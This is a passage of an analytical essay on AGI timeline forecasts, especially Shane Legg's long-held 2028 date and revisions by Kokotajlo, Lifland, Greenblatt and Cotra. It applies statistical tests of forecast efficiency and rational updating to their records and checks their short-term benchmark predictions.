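Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The two forecasts are therefore not independent, and their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one forecast alone.

Legg took from the book that computation and data would both grow exponentially for decades, as he explained in an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. This growth would make it increasingly valuable to find algorithms that could use large amounts of both, so researchers would probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computation and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. Legg then worked out from the trends that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on much more data than a person experiences in a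 lifetime. He thought that would be the first step towards AGI.

For ten years Legg's date was 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) tried to be more precise. His most likely year was still 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. The famous 2028 date therefore began as a small revision. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic, and the change came from writing down the whole distribution.

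| Date of forecast | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 |
| 2011, interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
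| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", defined in the same way | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Legg's two forecasts from 2011 have similar midpoints but differ widely on how late AGI might arrive. In December he described a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, its median is about 2027 and its 90% date is about 2036. In the interview he had put the 90% date at 2050.

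Both 2011 forecasts assumed that no catastrophe would interrupt progress. Neither defined its target precisely. Legg said in the interview that "human level" was a vague term because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

Legg later defined minimal AGI, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, he would first give the AI a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how well people typically perform. Failing any of them would rule it out. A team would then spend a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, with permission to examine its inner workings. If they found none, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived.

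Legg defines full AGI as covering everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. If by "human level" in 2009 he meant the typical person, his date is still 2028, but if he meant the full human range, it has slipped to 2031–2034.

His 2009 post doesn't make clear which he meant, but he has kept the same definition since 2023 and has not loosened it to claim success. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, disagreed. He didn't think the model met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires AI to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

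The definition also changes how Legg's date compares with other people's. The AI Futures Project's target, AI as good as top experts at virtually everything, is much closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI. At the end of 2025, Legg's forecast of 2031–2034 for full AGI fell between Kokotajlo's median of about 2030 and Lifland's of 2035, so by then he wasn't an outlier.

### What it takes to keep a date

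Legg has kept his date for about fifteen years, while Kokotajlo kept his 2027 median for two. In both cases, keeping the date was rational only if evidence for earlier AGI made up for each year that passed without it.

His interview percentiles from 2011 show how much this required. If we join them with straight lines and take each year to mean the end of that year, the probability of AGI rises from 10% in 2018 to 50% in 2028, reaching 42% by the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, 58 points of probability remain. The new median is the date by which half of those are used up, when the original line reaches 42 + 29, or 71%. The line climbs only 40 points in the 22 years after 2028, so it doesn't reach 71% until mid-2040.

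The table repeats this calculation for earlier years. For each date, the last column gives the factor by which favourable evidence would have had to multiply Legg's odds by then.

| If AGI has not arrived by the end of | Median, with no other news | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Increase in odds needed to restore 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Late 2031 | 44% | 1.25 times |
| 2023 | Early 2037 | 29% | 2.5 times |
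| 2025 | Mid-2039 | 19% | 4.2 times |
| 2026 | Mid-2040 | 14% | 6.25 times |

Cotra's 2022 revision required evidence that roughly tripled her odds for 2036. By this calculation, Legg needed evidence about twice that strong to keep his date unchanged. But this result depends heavily on how much probability his forecast gave to late dates. With the log-normal curve he described in December 2011, the same fifteen years without AGI would move his median only to about 2031, and evidence that slightly less than tripled his odds would restore a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

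Either factor is modest for a period in which AI went from struggling to label photographs to doing much of the programming at the leading companies. But the evidence had to be better than Legg expected, and it isn't obvious that it was. He told Patel that training on more than a lifetime's data, the first step in his forecast, had become possible. If he was nearly sure in 2011 that this would happen in the 2020s, he had little reason to raise his odds when it did, while the years without AGI were still a reason to lower them. To justify leaving his forecast unchanged, he would have to name developments that went better than he would have expected by 2026 if AGI hadn't arrived by then.

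Alternatively, Legg may not have redone the estimate. When the host of the 2025 podcast asked whether he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, he said yes and pointed to his blog from 2009. He may have had a fresh calculation in mind, but we would expect the same answer from someone who checks now and then whether an old number still feels right.

On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Ten weeks earlier he had still been at 50%, so the change less than doubled the odds. The shift from his 2011 percentiles is much larger. Updated only for the passage of time, they give a 7% chance of AGI in 2027, and moving from 7% to 65% takes a 25-fold increase in the odds.

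### Why people remember these two

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted when AGI would arrive by extrapolating computing power before either Kurzweil or Legg did. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching the human brain would take ten trillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. In *Robot* (1999) he raised the estimate tenfold and expected robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040.

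The move from 2010 to 2040 overstates how far Moravec revised his view, because the first date was for the hardware and the second was for robots that could use it. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold higher requirement adds only five years. But the hardware forecast shows the weakness of predicting AI from computing power. Legg remarked in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about ten trillion operations a second. Desktop computers had reached Moravec's original figure for the brain, but human-level AI was still far off.

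Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times higher than Moravec's first one. At the same rate of doubling, that difference adds about 16 years to the forecast. Had Kurzweil used Moravec's number and kept the rest of his argument, he would have predicted human-level AI for around 2013, and few people would now cite him as a prophet. Neither man had strong evidence for his estimate, so Kurzweil was partly lucky to arrive at 2029.

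Other forecasts failed. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied decades of AI predictions, cite Turing's expectation that a machine would pass his test by 2000, and a 2011 prediction that AI would replace scientists within a decade. They also found that more than a third of forecasters put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, regardless of when they wrote. Legg's mean date in 2009 was 19 years away, within that range.

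Many others were making similar forecasts at the time. One commenter under Legg's post had independently published almost the same estimate. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, placed Legg's forecast in a "flock of optimistic predictions" for 2020, 2025 and similar dates, and thought they were likely to be wrong because the brain doesn't work like an algorithm. That objection looks much weaker now, but the remark is good evidence that such forecasts were common.

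A group like that will include some forecasters who look steady and prescient even if none of them has any skill. Imagine 30 forecasters in the year 2000 who each pick a different year from 2011 to 2040 and never revise it. By the end of 2026, 16 of them have been wrong. The five who picked 2027 to 2031 appear to have known something, and journalists will ask about their methods, while the nine with later dates seem rather cautious. If AGI arrives in 2038, journalists will turn to a different forecaster.

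Kurzweil, Legg and Moravec were all right that growing computation would drive AI, at a time when most researchers disagreed. TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of deep learning, thought Legg's forecast was crazy until 2023. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, treats the 2020 language model GPT-3 as the decisive public sign that the world the three men had described was here. Moravec changed his dates and the other two didn't, so their method should be judged separately from their dates. Being right about what drives progress makes a good date more likely, but the date can still be wrong by decades.

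### Telling foresight from stubbornness

Legg's figure has been almost too steady for someone who regularly recalculated it. A published 50% probably covers anything from 45% to 55%. For his estimate to stay in that range, AI news had to offset the effect of the passing years on his odds to within about 20% either way, multiplying them by 2.5 by the end of 2023 and by 4.2 two years later. AI news doesn't arrive that smoothly. But there are only three dated checks between 2023 and September 2026, two of them less than a year apart, so the steadiness is only weak evidence that he wasn't re-estimating from scratch.

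In the discussion under Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, objected that a 90% range of 2018–2036 was far too narrow when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends gave similar dates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect. When Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a leading cognitive scientist who disagreed strongly, Legg replied that cognitive science was unlikely to help AGI development. He may have been right, but forecasters who count only the experts who share their approach will rarely find reason to revise their dates.

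Legg can also be compared with Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis had narrowed his forecast to two to three years. The two men have access to much of the same unpublished research. If that research surprised Hassabis, Legg either expected it or was slow to react. Legg's own increase in November makes a slow reaction more plausible than it was in September.

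A better record would contain a full distribution at each date for a fixed target, because a forecaster who is updating should show it in the tails even if the median doesn't move. In 2011 Legg gave 2050 as his 90% date, but in the later interviews he mostly gave only a 50% date. In December 2025 he said he expected full AGI within a decade. Since minimal AGI has to come first, that is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives only after 2050. It suggests that his late tail had shrunk while his median stayed the same, which is the best sign in his record that he was responding to new information.

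It would also help to know in advance which events would move the date. Legg came close to this at the end of 2011, when he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned these abilities separately, but none that combined them. The system that came closest, DeepMind's Gato, came out in 2022. Legg had never said how a delay of two or three years would affect his 2028 forecast, so the miss isn't evidence for or against the way he updates.

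Kurzweil's record supports even less of this analysis because he gave no probabilities. We can't work out how much good news he needed between 1999 and 2024 to justify keeping his date, or whether he got it. He could have published the same year each time whether his probability of AGI by that year stayed at 55% or rose from 55% to 95%.

Legg's provisional 65% leaves a 35% chance that 2027 will end without minimal AGI. He hasn't said how that 35% is distributed over later years, but he still could. If most of it falls in 2028 and 2029, his median a year from now should be around 2029. If much of it is spread over the following decades, as it was in his 2011 interview, his median should be well into the 2030s.

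## Comparing many forecasters and testing their revisions statistically

A single forecaster makes too few revisions to separate bad luck from bad reasoning, so it helps to look at many forecasters together. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI tools for research and forecasting, does this in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* for 15 forecasts, starting from about 2023. Thirteen come from individuals, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Hassabis. The other two are the Metaculus median and FutureSearch's own forecast.

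The author included only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. Their definition of AGI also had to be close to AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author applied this rule generously, accepting both a superhuman coder and AI that can do 99% of remote jobs. Mixing these definitions could create or hide a revision of several years, since Lifland's January 2026 forecast put almost three years between automated coding and AGI.

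The author also simplified the timing by assigning each forecast to one of four dates: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. The graph therefore shows at most three changes per forecaster and omits any change that a forecaster made and reversed between two of those dates. Forecasters expressed their uncertainty in different ways, so the author guessed or extrapolated to turn their ranges into 80% intervals. The graph shows the direction of the revisions more reliably than their size.

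| Period | Usual direction | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Sooner | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI |
| During 2025 | Later | Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, was the only one to move sooner |
| January to April 2026 | Sooner | None among those who revised |

Kokotajlo was another exception in the earliest period, because his median moved from 2027 to 2028. During 2025, he and Lifland moved their forecasts later, as did others including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community.

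The fact that many forecasters moved their dates in the same direction isn't evidence of irrationality. Conservation of expected evidence limits how one person's successive revisions can relate to each other, but it doesn't stop fifteen people from reacting in the same way to the same surprise. It would count against them if they had moved to earlier dates in one period because they had moved too little in the period before, but the usual direction in the graph changed twice.

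### Shared news

Public events explain much of the pattern. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, encouraged forecasts of early AGI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, recounted in early 2026 that the models' skill at mathematics and coding then failed to carry over to chores like booking a flight. Most of their gains also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which costs money on every question. During 2025, the Metaculus median for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

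Six months later, the podcast's host, Wiblin, described the opposite shift in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He said his own dates had moved about a year sooner, partly because useful AI agents had arrived about a year before he expected. He was also correcting his January argument that thinking time was an obstacle. It was less of one than he had claimed, because a new analysis of METR's data found that AI's costs had stayed at around 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Anyone who had accepted the original argument would have moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026 because of a single mistake.

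A large group of forecasters provides much less information when their revisions have shared causes. If the average correlation between the revisions of n forecasters is ρ, their average revision is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For 15 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 15/8, or fewer than two.

The forecasters also influence each other. In August 2025, Greenblatt's assessment of the year helped to push Kokotajlo's median later, and Cotra had deferred to Greenblatt earlier in the year. All three are in FutureSearch's graph. In an older example, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI an average probability of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 in January 2023. This implies about 50% by the end of 2042, whereas a few months earlier the group had given only 32% by late 2042. Samotsvety (2023) attributed the change to further thought,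 time spent using new AI systems and less reliance on sceptical starting assumptions. It also thanked Lifland, whose own median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, for contributing, so the two revisions probably drew on some of the same conversations.

Wiblin also quotes a more direct measure of surprise, which is more informative than a change of median. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote that the world was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021. If he meant that he had then given AI only about a 10% chance of advancing this fast, his surprise was uncomfortable for a forecaster but quite ordinary.

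FutureSearch's author ends by admitting that they feel they know which way their forecast will move next. That feeling could be rational if the possible revisions are skewed, but the author would then need to say what rare news would move the forecast a long way in the other direction.

### Revisions by Greenblatt, Erdil and Hassabis

Greenblatt's record suits a statistical test better than most, because he gives probabilities for fixed dates. At the start of 2025 he thought there was a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

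His probability for the earlier date fell more because meeting it would have required unusually fast progress. He thought AI would probably have to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, leaving a year to get from there to automating research. That would require METR's time horizon to double every 96 days, which he gave only a 25% chance. The 2033 forecast didn't need such a pace. He saw a reasonable case that steady progress in 2025 should have raised his probability for that date, though he thought the disappointment outweighed it.

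Greenblatt reversed most of this in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he gave about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. He gave about 30% for a slightly easier milestone, at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 had therefore gone from 25% to 15% and back up to 26% in about 14 months.

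The immediate cause was a second surprise in the same direction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he didn't think this justified much of a revision, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again, even though he had already seen Opus 4.5. This suggests that he had underreacted to the first surprise, although two surprises are a small sample.

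Greenblatt also noted that some unsurprising news would have moved his dates earlier. He expected the growth of time horizons to accelerate. If the acceleration had begun exactly on his median date for it, his timelines would still have shortened, because they were long partly due to the small chance that each of many steps would take far longer than expected. Learning that one of these delays hasn't happened removes part of that long tail. A forecaster with such a tail will often move their dates earlier after an ordinary year, and should occasionally move them much later.

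Erdil moved his median by far more years, from 40 years away in November 2023 to 2040 in his 2026 debate with Kokotajlo. Two forecasts for slightly different milestones can't show whether one revision predicts the next. The change in probability may also have been moderate. If he had originally spread his 50% evenly over the 40 years, he would have given about 21% to 2040 or earlier. His probability for that date would then have risen from 21% to 50%, not much more than Cotra's move from 15% to 35% for 2036.

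Part of Hassabis's apparent revision reflects only the passage of time. Kanchwala quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer" in October 2026, when he expected AGI in two to three years. Earlier that year he had said three to five. If he said that in January, the middle of his range moved from early 2030 to spring 2029, or about nine months earlier. The rest of the reduction came from the nine months that had passed. According to 80,000 Hours, he had also said three to five years around the start of 2025, so repeating that range a year later pushed his expected date a year further out. His October 2026 forecast roughly returned to the original date. Other outlets reported longer ranges from him in February 2026, and if those are right, his shift toward an earlier date was larger.

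### Whether one revision predicts the next

Economists have long had a test for underreaction that uses nothing but a forecaster's own past forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Past revisions are part of that information, so they shouldn't help anyone to predict the next revision. If f(t) is the forecast at time t and r(t) = f(t) − f(t−1) is the latest revision, a simple version of the test estimates b in this equation:

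r(t) = b × r(t−1) + error

An efficient forecaster has b = 0. A positive b means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, which suggests underreaction, while a negative b means they tend to reverse.

Suppose some news should raise a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 36%, but the forecaster moves only half of the remaining distance at each update. Their next three forecasts will be 28%, 32% and 34%, so the revisions are 8, 4 and 2 points, and b is 0.5. Someone who saw the 8-point rise could have predicted the 4-point one.

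Nordhaus applied the idea to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests. Professional forecasters in other fields have therefore often underreacted to new information, and AGI forecasters may have done so too.

Lifland's medians give some support to this. Up to April 2026 he moved them by −10, −12, −3, −3, −1, +2, +2 and −1.5 years, leaving out a change in January 2026 that may be only rounding. The correlation between each revision and the next is about 0.7, based on seven pairs. If successive revisions were unrelated, a correlation that far from zero would occur roughly one time in twelve.

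But the result depends heavily on his oldest revisions. The six revisions since January 2024 give only five pairs, with a correlation of about 0.45, which could easily arise by chance. The older revisions also include his switch from forecasting transformative AI to forecasting AGI. And a median in the 2050s has more room to move earlier than one in the early 2030s, so the large moves would have tended to come first whether or not he was updating too slowly.

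### Whether people change their minds more than they learn

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's probability moves with how much more certain the person becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability:

M = Σ (p(t+1) − p(t))²

They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the starting value minus the final one:

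R = p(start) × (1 − p(start)) − p(end) × (1 − p(end))

For a rational forecaster, M and R are equal on average. Over a single step, M − R equals (2p(t) − 1) × (p(t) − p(t+1)). The forecaster already knows the first factor at time t. The second factor has an expected value of zero because a rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, so the product also has an expected value of zero.

Their example is somebody watching two tosses of a fair coin and estimating the chance that both will be heads.

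| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of two heads over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 50% | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. This equals the average reduction in uncertainty, which starts at 0.25 × 0.75 and falls to zero in every case. A forecaster whose movement consistently exceeds the reduction in uncertainty is overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before, while one whose movement consistently falls short is underreacting or interpreting new evidence to fit their existing view.

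Greenblatt's three figures for 2029 give a movement, or sum of squared changes, of 0.10² + 0.11², which is about 0.022. His uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192, so its reduction was negative. Movement exceeded that reduction by 0.027, which suggests overreaction. The repeated surprises from new models suggest underreaction.

Neither sign deserves much weight. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, and reaching that would take about 136 histories like Greenblatt's. Random variation also inflates the result. Greenblatt describes his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", and says he moved towards later dates by a moderate amount in a single week just by thinking. If his published figures vary at random with a standard deviation of five points, that variation alone would add about 0.01 to the excess over two revisions,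 more than a third of the total.

The same noise has the opposite effect on Nordhaus's test. A figure that is too high by chance produces a rise followed by a fall, and such reversals can hide a tendency to underreact.

Small movements are even harder to interpret. The forecaster described earlier thinks AGI will arrive in ten years if research avoids a wall, with a 15% risk of hitting one each year. If no wall appears, their probability rises ten times in a row, from just under 20% to 100%. The total movement is 0.078, about half of the initial uncertainty of 0.158. The forecaster has updated correctly, even though so little movement looks like severe underreaction. Movement is larger on average in the histories where research hits a wall, which brings the expected movement up to the initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that one history of very small steps can never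 rule out rational updating.

Their method can test a series of mean dates only if we know the variance of the forecast at each step. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how often a rational forecaster can make large revisions to them, but dates have no such bounds. A rational forecaster's mean date could move back and forth between 2030 and 2035 a hundred times if each move also carried a tiny chance of a jump by many centuries. Most AGI forecasters publish medians, and the rule doesn't apply to medians even when the variance is known. The intervals in FutureSearch's graph are guesses, so they can't supply the missing information.

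Augenblick and Rabin also simulated people who underreact mildly to news, to see how often each test would detect the underreaction. If news should multiply the odds by 3, these people multiply them by about 2.5.

| Number of separate histories | Detected by comparing movement with uncertainty | Detected by checking whether one revision predicts the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% of the time | 8% |
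| 30 | 25% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 14% |

Both tests also give false alarms for rational people about 5% to 7% of the time, so with ten histories they are hardly better than guessing. This is true even though the simulated histories were independent and each included up to 100 pieces of news. The AGI forecasters' histories are much shorter and far from independent.

### Small steps and accurate forecasts

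Larger samples exist for questions that resolve within months. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project ran a forecasting tournament on world events for a US intelligence research agency. Augenblick and Rabin analysed about 3,400 of its forecasters and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Nordhaus had found the opposite problem in the forecasters he studied, who revised too little.

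In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they might overreact to individual model releases and respond too slowly to several years of rapid growth.

The tournament also shows why small revisions shouldn't by themselves count as a fault. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 forecasters who each updated on at least ten questions. The typical revision was 20 percentage points, and people made an average of two forecasts per question. Those who made small, frequent revisions had the best Brier scores, at 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The tournament's elite "superforecasters"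 revised more than twice as often as the others, by 11 points at a time.

Forecasters who made small revisions did so mainly because they had been more accurate from the start and had less to correct. Frequent revisers were no more accurate than others at first, but they improved over time. To test whether making smaller revisions would in itself improve accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision reduced by up to 30%. This made accuracy worse, raising Brier scores by as much as 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores, but only by 0.3%.

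That gain suggests slight underreaction, which appears to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's result from much the same data. Atanasov and colleagues also applied the movement test and found too much movement on average, with appropriate levels only among forecasters who revised in small steps. A forecaster could have both faults by moving too much along the way and still ending up too close to the starting forecast. The simulation scored only the final forecast, so it would not detect the excess movement.

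People who re-entered an old forecast unchanged did slightly worse, all else being equal. This counts slightly against Legg's habit of repeating his 50%, but the median question in the tournament lasted only 81 days. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to fields where large, sudden shifts are much more common, and AI may be one of those fields. Greenblatt's revisions of 10 and 11 points are close to the superforecasters' average, and Cotra's 20-point revision for 2036 matches the ordinary forecasters' average. This is little evidence of how good their forecasts are, because Greenblatt and Cotra revised after months or years rather than days or weeks.

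### Counting changes of direction

When a record contains only medians, counting how often the direction changes avoids some of these problems because it ignores the size of each revision. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records through November 2026 each contain ten changes, not counting those of January 2026, which may come from rounding. Their last two entries concern milestones other than AGI, but both men clearly moved their dates earlier.

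| Forecaster | Directions, in order | Changes of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 sooner, 3 later, 3 sooner | 2 |
| Lifland | 5 sooner, 2 later, 3 sooner | 2 |

Ten revisions give nine chances to change direction. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, there would be 2⁹, or 512, equally likely patterns. One pattern has no changes, nine have one and 36 have two, so the chance of two or fewer is 46/512, or about 9%. If the January 2026 revisions were real, each man has 11 revisions, still with only two changes of direction, and the chance falls to about 5%.

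These results are weak evidence of underreaction, and they change with small choices about which forecasts to include. Kokotajlo's medians for 2018 and early 2020 are guesses made later from his probabilities for 2040. Starting with his published median of 2030 leaves eight revisions and two changes of direction in seven chances, which would happen by chance 23% of the time. Lifland's result is also weaker without the November update, with two changes of direction in eight chances, which would happen by chance 14% of the time.

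Multiplying the two men's results to get a probability below 1% would be a mistake, because one man's count largely repeats the other's. Both switched to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in April 2026, and their last three revisions appeared in the same joint updates.

A coin flip may also be the wrong comparison, because a rational forecaster's revisions can be skewed, with frequent small moves in one direction and rare large ones in the other. If each revision independently had an 80% chance of being sooner, ten revisions would include two or fewer changes of direction about 47% of the time. But the moves later would then have to be much larger than the moves sooner, and the published dates show little sign of this. Lifland's two moves later were two years each, smaller than four of the five moves sooner that preceded them, and Kokotajlo's were no more than about two years. This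 doesn't rule out skew, because medians are a poor guide to changes in probability.

### How unlikely the largest changes were

For forecasters who published probabilities, the p/q bound limits the chance that a forecaster's probability ever rises from p to q. It holds for any number of revisions and doesn't require comparing them to coin flips. For a fall, the bound applies to the probability that the event won't happen. When Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would automate research by 2029 from 25% to 15%, his probability that it wouldn't rose from 75% to 85%, so the bound on the chance of such a drop is 75/85, or about 88%.

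| Forecaster and period | Event | Change in probability | Highest chance of ever making the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 43% |
| Samotsvety, late 2022 to January 2023 | AGI by late 2042 | 32% to about 50% | 64% |
| Greenblatt, January to August 2025 | Full automation of AI research by 2029 | 25% to 15% | 88% |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 to March 2026 | The same | 15% to about 26% | 58% |
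| Lifland, August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | At most about 20%, to over 50% | 40% |

None of these changes is improbable enough to show that a forecaster updated irrationally. However, the limits are generous because they cover any future time at which the forecaster might reach the new figure. Lifland took three months and Samotsvety only a few months, so if they were updating rationally, their actual chances of moving that far in that time should have been lower. Samotsvety's figures also combine several people's forecasts, and the group that answered in January was similar but not identical to the earlier one.

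The limits for the four rises in the table multiply to about 6%, which is more suggestive. But multiplying them treats the rises as independent, even though the forecasters were responding to overlapping news. A low figure is also easy to get by collecting the largest revisions of well-known forecasters and leaving out the people whose probabilities hardly changed.

### Missing forecasts and later reversals

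Forecasters choose when to publish, and that choice can bias the record of their revisions. If a rational forecaster publishes whenever their probability has moved five points in either direction, their revisions will still average zero. But if the same forecaster publishes only when AGI looks closer, their published revisions will all be rises.

Augenblick and Rabin show that their equality still holds when forecasters publish selectively, as long as the record includes the final outcome. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, a forecaster who published only increases in their probability of AGI by that date will have to end at 0%, and that last change will include all the changes they didn't publish. Until the outcome is known, the record lacks the change that would offset the published increases. Nearly every record of AGI forecasts has this problem, and FutureSearch's requirement of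 two forecasts may add to it, since people who have changed their minds have more reason to publish again.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, which shows that they report revisions in either direction. This is stronger evidence against selective publication than against underreaction, because it doesn't show that their previous revisions toward sooner dates were the right size. Lifland's median fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. Whether he could have predicted that drop depends on what he knew during those years, so the July 2025 corrections to his model have no bearing on it.

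Opposite errors can also average out. A forecaster who underreacts for four years and then overreacts for one may have an average revision close to zero. Augenblick and Rabin found an example in the betting market Betfair, where movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced over whole sporting events even though bettors overreacted early and underreacted later.

By some measures, a reversal makes a record less likely. Suppose Cotra had gone from 15% to 35% and then back to 15%. Her count of directions would look more normal, because one revision would reverse the other. But her movement would have doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, while her uncertainty ended where it began. Under the p/q bound, the rise had at most a 43% chance and the return then had at most a 76% chance, so she should have put the chance of both at no more than about one in three.

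## How the same forecasters' short-term predictions turned out

Many of the same forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, company revenues or time horizons for dates that have since passed. We can't yet check their AGI dates, but we can check these predictions and count how often progress was faster or slower than the forecaster expected.

A single miss is weak evidence that a forecaster is biased. If someone gives a median and an 80% interval for many unrelated quantities, about half of the results should land above the median and one in ten above the interval. A forecaster whose results keep landing near the top of the interval is expecting too little progress, and can find this out within a year or two.

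### Lifland's misses on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years, and Lifland took part. By June 2022, two of the four results lay outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Lifland wrote that year that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, which he thought would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if the contest's website hadn't limited how wide a forecast could be.

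He blamed his error on underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew attention to language models, and on giving too little weight to how quickly models had mastered earlier language benchmarks. On numerical questions across many topics, too many results had also landed where he thought them least likely, so his intervals were too narrow as well as too low.

The forecasters found the error harder to correct for distant dates than for near ones. After the MATH result, Lifland moved his median for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. Steinhardt, whose first-round forecasts had also been too low, made new forecasts for MATH and MMLU one year ahead. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, close to his medians.

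### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

Cotra's predictions for 2025 missed in both directions. The year-end benchmark scores she predicted in December 2024 were nearly all too high. She also expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that miss may come from her 2024 starting figure of $4.5 billion. If the true figure was $6.4 billion, as a friend of hers estimated, the same growth rate would have led her to predict about $24 billion.

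Other forecasters did reasonably well on the 2025 benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The exception was the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and AI reached 82%.

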